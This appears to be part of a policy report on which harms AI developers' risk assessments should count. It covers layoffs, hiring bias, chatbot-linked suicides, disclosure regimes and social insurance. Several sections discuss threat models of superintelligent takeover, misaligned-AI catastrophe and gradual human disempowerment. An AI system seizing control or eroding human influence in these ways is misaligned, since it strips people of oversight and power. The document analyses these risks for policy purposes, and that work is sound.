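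US courts have started to consider whether a company between the AI developer and the employer can be liable for discrimination. Derek Mobley, a job applicant over 40, sued the software firm Workday in 2023, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by age, race and disability. Workday argued that it wasn't the employer. In 2024 a federal judge in California let the case continue on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, and in 2025 she allowed the age claims to proceed as a collective action. Neither ruling decided whether the tools were biased. The agent theory fits a model developer less well than it fits Workday, because employers hand part of the hiring decision to the screening firm and may never deal with the developer.

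### Does measuring a harm give it an owner?

In 2021, Metcalf, Moss and colleagues argued in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* that the "impacts" in an impact assessment are constructed for evaluation. When a family near an airport loses sleep, for example, the assessor records decibels as a proxy, and that choice of measure also determines what the airport has to answer for. If there is no agreed measure for another harm, such as a neighbourhood's loss of trust, the assessor cannot record it and nobody becomes responsible for it. Metcalf, Moss and colleagues wanted assessors to keep impacts as close as possible to actual harms and to involve the people affected.

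In the Canadian benefits assessment, the department foresaw that its model could leave some claimants underpaid. But economic harm added only one point to the score, and most of the score came from questions about data, much as Metcalf and colleagues would predict.

The department still had to answer for the harm despite its low score. A claimant who thinks she has been underpaid can ask the department to reconsider and then appeal to a tribunal. The harm is most likely to go uncorrected when the model closes her case and she never learns that she was due more.

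Other cases also suggest that the argument goes too far if it treats measurement as decisive. When Garcia sued, there was no accepted measure of how much a chatbot contributes to a suicide, but her suit still named a company that had to respond. Lost earnings are easy to express in dollars, yet no developer has to answer for the $1.89 billion in the layoffs case. A measure seems to matter most when the assessor works alone from a form. When an injured person can bring a claim, a court can assign responsibility first and decide the amount later.

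*Assembling Accountability*, a report from the research institute Data & Society, lists "impact" and "harms and redress" as separate components of an assessment. An assessment can do well on impact and still offer nothing for harms and redress.

### Four remedies from other fields

| Remedy | Test cases it could reach | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Value-chain reporting, as in Scope 3 | Layoffs and hiring | The developer pays for the counting |
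| EU sustainability reporting | Layoffs, and possibly the suicides | The reporting company pays for the report |
| A duty to justify exclusions | All six | The developer pays for the explanation |
| Tax and social insurance | Layoffs, and medical care in the weapon case | Taxpayers or employers pay the people harmed |

Only the last of these gives money to anyone who was hurt.

### Scope 3 emissions

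The Greenhouse Gas Protocol, the most widely used standard for corporate carbon accounting, divides emissions into three scopes. Scope 1 covers a company's own chimneys and vehicles, Scope 2 covers the energy it buys, and Scope 3 covers the rest of its value chain, including customers' use of its products. When a delivery firm's van burns a litre of petrol, the firm reports the emissions under Scope 1, and the oil company reports the same emissions under Scope 3. The protocol deliberately counts them twice because both companies can help reduce them.

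An oil company that reports emissions under Scope 3 doesn't become legally responsible for them. California's climate disclosure law, SB 253, also protects companies from penalties for Scope 3 figures that they disclose in good faith and with a reasonable basis. SB 53 has nearly the opposite effect, because a developer that makes more promises can be penalized for breaking more of them.

Applied to the layoffs, each employer would report its own job cuts, and the developer would report the total across its customers. It would need a conversion factor. Suppose the model handles 300 million support conversations a year and a worker used to handle 10,000:

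300 million ÷ 10,000 = 30,000 jobs' worth of work

If a third of those conversations are ones no employer would have paid a person to answer, the figure falls to 20,000. Carbon accountants have a similar problem, but the chemistry of burning petrol doesn't depend on how a manager reorganises a department. A developer could report on hiring in the same way by combining rejection rates from the employers that use its model.

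The record of this approach is mixed. Scope 3 estimates are often rough, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission dropped a Scope 3 reporting requirement from its climate rule before adopting the rule in 2024. The evidence for disclosure is stronger for direct emissions. Downar and colleagues found in 2021 that British companies cut theirs by about 8% relative to similar firms elsewhere in Europe after the UK required them to disclose. But companies have less control over what their customers do, so disclosure could have a much smaller effect there.

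### EU sustainability reporting

The EU's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive of 2022 requires companies to report how they affect people and the environment, and how these matters affect their finances. Companies decide which topics are material, meaning important enough to report. One of the original standards covers a company's own workforce, including how many employees left during the year. Another covers workers elsewhere in the value chain, at both suppliers and customers, and its topics include secure employment.

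On a plain reading, a developer covered by the second standard would have to consider whether its model causes its customers' employees to lose their jobs. The standard would then be one of very few existing rules that direct a developer to consider the layoffs. Another standard, on consumers and end users, could cover the suicides. A developer could still decide that either topic wasn't material.

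The EU has since cut back the directive, which would originally have covered about 50,000 companies. In April 2025 it postponed reporting by two years for most of those that hadn't started, and in February 2026 it limited the duty to companies with more than 1,000 employees and over €450 million in turnover. Even an earlier, milder proposal would have removed about 80% of the companies originally covered. The body that drafts the standards also proposed cutting mandatory data points by 61%.

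Many of the 200 employers in the layoffs case would probably now be too small to report. The changes also let companies with up to 1,000 employees refuse requests for information that goes beyond a voluntary standard, so a developer that wanted to count its customers' layoffs might not get the figures.

### A duty to list and justify exclusions

A law could set a fixed list of harms and require developers to say whether they assessed each one and, if not, why. Similarly, under ISO 27001, an information security standard, an organisation goes through a list of possible controls and justifies each one it leaves out. OpenAI says its security programme is aligned with that standard.

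Under SB 53, a developer that redacts part of a published document must describe and justify the redaction and keep the original for five years. These duties don't cover harms the developer never wrote about.

For the suicides, a developer might have to write, "Not assessed, because each death is a separate incident." Readers could then dispute the reason or ask which other team was handling the problem. For the layoffs, the developer might write that employers are responsible, which would at least show that it had considered them. The outside list is essential because a developer that writes its own can leave a harm off. Few companies explain their exclusions voluntarily, as the low scores in SaferAI's comparison showed.

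Since the 1990s, listed companies in Britain have had to follow a code on corporate governance or explain why they don't. Many comply, but researchers and regulators have repeatedly found that some of those that don't give standard phrases instead of reasons. AI developers could also give stock answers, particularly if a frank one might be used against them in court. SB 53's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith would be worth copying. The law's penalty for false statements would need widening, because it covers only statements about catastrophic risk and the framework.

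Somebody also has to read developers' explanations for leaving harms out. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) describes a government agency that would require consultation with the people affected, make developers fix harms that a design change could reduce, and publish parts of the assessment. On its own, a duty to explain only produces an explanation, but an agency like this could make developers change the model when their reason is weak.

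### Tax and social insurance

Public insurance avoids the problem of many hands because it can pay people without anyone deciding who harmed them. A support worker who claims unemployment benefits in the US has to show that she lost her job through no fault of her own. She doesn't have to show that a model replaced her, that the model was defective, or which company trained it.

US employers fund unemployment benefits through a payroll tax, and an employer's rate rises if more of its former staff claim them. An employer that dismisses 150 people therefore pays some of the cost of their benefits. The link between layoffs and tax is loose because states cap the rate. The economist Robert Topel estimated in 1983 that this loose link accounted for roughly 30% of unemployment from temporary layoffs. The AI developer pays nothing extra unless a government taxes it separately, for example on its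 AI revenue.

Benefits usually last for months, but losses from displacement can last for decades. Wage insurance addresses this by covering part of the gap between a worker's old and new pay. A US programme for workers over 50 who lost their jobs to foreign trade paid half the gap for up to two years, with a limit of $10,000. A support worker whose pay fell from $45,000 to $36,000 would get $4,500 a year, or $9,000 over two years. Paying that to all 30,000 workers would cost $270 million, about a seventh of what they lose.

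Hyman, Kovak and Leive found that the programme got people back to work sooner and roughly paid for itself. But workers qualified only if the government certified that they had lost their jobs because of trade. The wider scheme it belonged to stopped accepting new groups of workers in 2022, when Congress let its authorisation lapse. A version for AI would again require someone to decide whether AI had caused the job losses, unless it covered everyone who loses a job.

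Social insurance also doesn't cover young people whom employers never hire. They have no previous wage to insure, and in most US states they haven't worked enough to claim unemployment benefits.

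## Arguments for a narrower and a wider boundary

Unemployment insurance can pay laid-off workers even if no AI developer counted their losses. Some people conclude from this that developers should leave such harms to other institutions. Others think developers' assessments already leave out too much. Each side has several arguments, and most depend on one doubtful premise.

### Limited attention

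One argument for a narrower boundary is that an assessment should cover only the worst harms, such as an engineered pandemic. A company has a limited number of testers, and its leaders can study only so many reports before a release. Every harm added to an assessment takes time from the others, and the worst harms need that time most. OpenAI gives a similar reason for its threshold of thousands of casualties.

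*Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns et al., 2025) describes the same worry about safety engineering. It quotes the journalist Reed Albergotti, who imagined making the US workplace safety agency responsible for discrimination and laid-off workers as well as injuries. But that agency can leave out discrimination because another agency, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, deals with it. A narrow AI assessment does little damage if somebody else assesses the harms it leaves out, but nobody does this for layoffs.

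Adding a harm also probably takes little time from the others. A biologist who tests a model's knowledge of pathogens wouldn't otherwise be testing it for age bias, and a company can hire more people. OpenAI expanded its mental health tests in 2025 and still delayed Astra over cybersecurity in 2026. Leaders' time is harder to expand, so the argument is stronger against letting dozens of harms block a release than against testing for them.

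The size of a harm is also a poor guide to where work does the most good. Suppose a company thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that its model will help someone carry out an attack that kills 100,000 people, which averages 100 deaths a year. If a month of work cuts that chance by a tenth, it saves 10 lives a year on average. If a month of work on long chatbot conversations would prevent half of the 60 suicides, it would save 30. Someone could still put the attack first because so many deaths at once might destabilise a country, but that is a reason to give large harms extra weight, not to ignore small ones.

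### What a company can measure

Outsiders can hold a company to a promise only if they can tell when the company has broken it. Many social harms have no agreed measure, so a framework that included them would contain promises that nobody could enforce.

Fearnley and colleagues accept much of this reasoning but still want a wider boundary. *Risk of What?* proposes adding psychological harm to the physical harms that safety engineers traditionally count, but not "systemic harm", which means widespread damage to communities or institutions, such as discrimination or weaker democracy. Engineers would struggle to estimate the likelihood of systemic harms, which develop slowly and depend on politics, culture and the economy. Including them would also make safety engineers responsible for almost every social goal.

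The proposal defines psychological harm as emotional or mental suffering or distress, and doesn't require the medical certificate that the EU's liability directive does. This is a low bar for counting something as harm, but it doesn't make every upsetting chatbot unsafe, because engineers would still ask whether the risk is acceptable.

Fearnley and colleagues draw a bow-tie diagram, a standard risk assessment tool, to show that existing methods are adequate. The unwanted event, a chatbot producing toxic content, goes in the middle. Causes such as poor monitoring go on the left, and consequences such as distress on the right. The engineer then adds controls on both sides. More adversarial testing could prevent the event, and limits on how much people use the chatbot could reduce the damage afterwards.

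Under this proposal, a developer would count a user's distress before it led to a suicide. Economic and political harms would belong to "ethical AI", a broader category that includes safety. Fearnley and colleagues don't say who should assess the rest of that category.

Their distinction between psychological and systemic harm is also hard to maintain. They suggest that people whom AI systems wrongly accused of owing money probably suffered psychologically. Many of the 40,000 rejected applicants and 30,000 laid-off workers surely did too. An assessor who counted all that distress would be assessing discrimination and job loss after all.

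Another weakness of the measurement argument is that a promise can be enforceable without a measure of harm. For example, a developer could promise to publish the number of support conversations its model handles each quarter. Anyone could check whether it had done so, even if nobody knew how many jobs the figure represented.

Supporters of a wider boundary reply that measuring a harm costs money, so companies develop measures only once they have to count it. Fearnley and colleagues note that safety engineers learned to assess environmental damage by working with specialists, and expect the same to work for mental health. But companies sometimes develop measures voluntarily, as OpenAI did when it built tests for emotional reliance that its framework didn't require. The EU's code does require developers to assess loss of control, yet the large public benchmarks still barely test for it. Requiring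 developers to count a harm probably makes it more likely that someone will develop a measure, but doesn't ensure that the measure will be good.

### What a developer can control

Most people think it unfair to hold someone responsible for something they can't change. A developer can't stop 200 employers from reorganising their support teams, so on this view it shouldn't have to count the resulting layoffs.

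In *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), Zwetsloot and Dafoe explain why assessors overlook such effects. Analysts usually divided AI risks into misuse, where a person does something harmful, and accidents, where a system does something unintended. Both categories focus on the last step before the harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted analysts to also consider structural risk, which arises when a technology changes the conditions in which people compete and make decisions.

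Zwetsloot and Dafoe give the historical example of Europe's railways before the First World War. On one prominent interpretation, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped to cause the war even though the trains worked as intended. They also mention labour displacement as a possible structural effect of AI.

Their article notes that a longer causal chain offers more places to intervene, which favours a wider boundary. But they also assume that in many situations changing one actor's behaviour would leave the risk about the same, which favours a narrower one. If one developer refused to sell its model for support work, for example, the employers would probably buy another. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise concludes that if AI displaces workers on a large scale, much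 of the risk management would have to happen downstream, by managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met.

"Structural risk" would be a poor entry on a list of harms that developers must count, because the category would have vague boundaries, as *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* notes. Even an apparent accident can have structural causes. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian after engineers had turned off its emergency braking. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, the engineers feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars.

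Control over a harm can be partial, but the argument from control treats it as all or nothing. A developer can't prevent the layoffs, but it can choose when to release the model and whom to warn. If it told the government six months before release that a new model could do most support work, officials would have time to prepare. A developer can also count a harm without paying for it, so the courts' fear of unlimited liability is no reason to leave the harm out of the assessment. Control seems more relevant to what the developer should do about a harm than to whether it should count the harm.

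Supporters of a wider boundary add that the developer often has the best information, particularly about how people use its model. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), for example, looks for signs of disempowerment in real use of language models. It treats people as empowered if they see reality accurately, sense what matters to them and act on it. Outsiders would find disempowerment hard to study without records of conversations.

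Developers have only part of the information about layoffs and hiring, because employers hold the records. Where developers do have the best information, they have more reason to share it than to assess it alone, because a company may judge evidence about its own product too favorably.

### Who should decide about jobs and politics

One argument for a narrower boundary is that developers should leave jobs and politics out of their risk assessments. Citizens disagree about how fast jobs should change, who should share the gains and what kinds of political persuasion are acceptable. In a democracy, the authority to settle such questions belongs to elected governments rather than AI companies.

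This is the strongest argument for a narrower boundary when the question is whether to block a release. A developer that held back a model to protect support workers would be making economic policy for everyone, including customers who would have paid less. Many economists would also object that part of the lost wages goes to other people and so is not a loss to society.

The argument is much weaker as an objection to counting layoffs. A government needs an estimate of how many there will be to decide how to respond, and a developer that publishes one leaves that decision to the government. Choosing between a gross and a net figure is partly a value judgement, but the developer can avoid that choice by publishing the workers' losses and the employers' savings separately.

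### Small harms that add up

The simplest argument for a wider boundary is that 60 separate deaths, such as suicides, matter as much as 60 deaths in one explosion, so an assessment that counts only the explosion is arbitrary. Few people would reject the moral premise that these deaths matter equally. But it doesn't follow that the same team should deal with both, since preventing explosions and preventing suicides take different skills.

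Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, makes the more ambitious argument that small harms can interact to cause a catastrophe larger than their sum. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse in humanity's prospects. In the usual "decisive" accounts, one abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, causes the catastrophe. In an "accumulative" account, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

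Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake content has made public debate almost impossible, and mass surveillance has destroyed trust in governments. A cyberattack then cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and the distrusted governments can't restore order. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

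She answers two objections. The first is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that today's world is far more interconnected, as the spread of COVID-19 and its economic effects showed. Interconnection makes a global crisis more plausible, but it doesn't show that the damage would be permanent.

The second objection is that nobody could track so many interacting effects. Kasirzadeh replies that this complexity is a reason to build better monitoring, with thresholds and early warning signals. She shows why such monitoring would be useful but acknowledges that it needs significant development, and she does not yet show that it would work.

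Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios of this kind include feedback that worsens the risks but none that slows them, so society moves towards disaster without meaningful resistance from people. This is slightly unfair to Kasirzadeh, whose diagram of rising risk allows for temporary recoveries. But her scenario does give voters, unions and protest movements little influence over the outcome.

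Jedlička's objection also gives some reason for concern, because he thinks the expectation of very advanced AI could lead to major social conflict before the technology arrives, much as a rumour can cause a run on a healthy bank. An assessor who accepted this view would have more social effects to consider.

Accumulative risk also creates a problem for rules that judge one decision at a time. In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, Vredenburgh uses Kasirzadeh's distinction to argue that philosophers have considered too few ways a catastrophe could happen. The precautionary principle she discusses tells decision-makers to avoid policies with a suitable likelihood of very serious harm. If the risk builds up slowly, no single year of AI development would obviously violate that principle.

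The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne agree that this is a political difficulty but think an ideal version of the principle could handle it. Each year's development makes further development more likely, so an assessor should include that effect. The total risk will also pass the limit at some point, even if it is hard to tell when. Suppose the limit is 3% and each new model adds half a percentage point. A developer that considers only marginal risk would approve the seventh model just as it approved the first six, even though the seventh takes the total to 3.5%.

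### Losing influence without an incident

California's single-incident rule can't count a harm that has no incident. That much is true by definition, so the argument against the rule depends on whether a severe harm of this kind is likely. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, give the most detailed case that it is:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
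2. People influence these systems deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. They also influence them simply because the systems need their work.
3. If AI replaces that work, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. Trouble spreads between systems. For example, companies that grow rich from AI can use the money to influence laws.
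6. People could eventually become unable to command resources or affect what happens to them, perhaps permanently.

A government that depends on taxes from its citizens' work has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. If most of its revenue came from AI companies, it would have less reason to listen to its citizens. People as a whole could lose influence this way even if every AI system did exactly what its user asked.

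In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the AI researcher Tom Davidson disputes the claim that people would lose power if they lost their wages. He argues that even if nobody earned wages, people would still own companies, land and other capital, and could tax whatever AI systems earned. He expects power to end up with a small group of owners and officials, who would have strong reason to protect their position. He guesses that if developers can make AI systems do what people want, everyone losing power is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He also thinks handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be good for people.

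Ownership may protect people less than Davidson suggests. Property rights depend on a state that enforces them, and someone who loses her savings needs wages to fall back on. But he raises a serious objection to the claim that everyone would lose power.

California's threshold would miss a case in which a few thousand people gradually gained control of the economy while everyone else lost influence, because there would be no single incident.

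Davidson also argues that people can respond to gradual problems as they emerge, when they will know more and have help from AI. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people would coordinate in time, because companies and states that gave up the benefits of AI would fall behind those that didn't. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that people might not detect subtle losses of control until they had already given up their authority. Waiting is therefore sensible only if someone monitors for gradual problems in the meantime.

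Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking measures such as AI's share of the economy, how many major corporate decisions AI systems make, and how much popular content people still create. A developer could supply some of the data, but statistical agencies would have to collect most of it.

### Which disagreements evidence could settle

Research could show that one side is wrong about the factual premises in these arguments, but more data wouldn't settle the premises about values.

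| Premise | Fact or value? | What would help settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a harm takes work away from worse ones | Fact | Companies' budgets and staff time before and after they add one |
| Measures appear only once a harm must be counted | Fact | The dates of new tests and new duties |
| The developer has the best information | Fact, and it varies by harm | A comparison of developers' and employers' records |
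| Small harms can combine into a collapse | Fact | Simulations and early warning data, though neither exists in a reliable form |
| A developer should count only what it can control | Value | Public debate about responsibility |
| Jobs and politics are for governments to decide | Value | Public debate, informed by evidence of how governments respond |
| Deaths in separate incidents matter as much as deaths in one | Value | Moral argument |
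| Gradual loss of influence would be a catastrophe | Both | Evidence on who makes decisions, and a view on who should |

The last premise is the hardest to classify. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people could stay numerous and prosperous while permanently losing influence over the future. Whether they had been disempowered would depend partly on which kinds of influence matter and whose interests count, so assessors could agree on every fact about such a world and still disagree about whether it was a disaster.

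### Tiers with different duties

A boundary doesn't have to give every counted harm the same treatment. Google's framework already has two levels of harm, and a law could go further. The six test cases might be divided like this:

| Tier | What the developer must do | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Can block a release | Test, add safeguards and hold the model back if the risk stays too high | Weapon, intrusion |
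| Must reduce | Test before release, fix what it can and publish the results | Suicides, hiring |
| Must report | Estimate the effect and publish the data | Layoffs, opinion |

Sorting harms into tiers would answer much of the argument about attention, because leaders would have to consider only a few harms before each release. It would also keep developers from making employment policy. But companies might press to have every inconvenient harm put in the lowest tier. A rule for moving harms up would help prevent this. For example, suicide could move to the top tier if investigators linked a chatbot to more than 50 deaths in a year, whether in one incident or many.

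Kasirzadeh instead proposes dividing risks by how a catastrophe would develop. For decisive risks, she wants central control of advanced AI development, similar to the rules against nuclear proliferation. For accumulative risks, she wants a network of bodies that each monitor one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators watch for threats to the whole banking system. She aims to close the gaps between separate risk frameworks, where harms can build up unnoticed.

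### Reporting without limits on release

A more modest option is to require developers to report on a wider range of harms without making them hold back a model. A developer might publish how many support conversations its model handles, how its hiring recommendations differ by age, and how often users show signs of distress.

A duty only to report suits the layoffs well, since the government and the employers have most of the power to respond. It also fits Davidson's view that people can deal with gradual problems as they emerge. But it suits the suicides badly, because a company could find in tests before release that a new model encouraged vulnerable users to harm themselves, report the result, and release the model anyway.

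### A separate assessment by a public body

A public body could assess the harms that no single company can see. For the layoffs, it could combine developers' usage data with employers' payroll records and estimate the total across all 200 employers. For hiring, it could compare rejection rates across every tool built on the same model. The body would have no product to sell, and it could answer to an elected government for its value judgements.

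A body that estimates an AI model's effects on workers would need staff who understood both AI and labour markets, and the legal power to demand the data. It would also have to work quickly, because an estimate published two years after the model's release would come too late for most of the workers.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that if people rely on the state to protect them from AI's economic effects, they become more dependent on the state just as it becomes less dependent on them. A government that saved money by replacing its own staff with AI might not want its assessors to look closely at job losses. The assessing body would therefore need some independence from the government as well as from the companies, perhaps like a national statistics office that publishes unemployment figures whether or not ministers like them.
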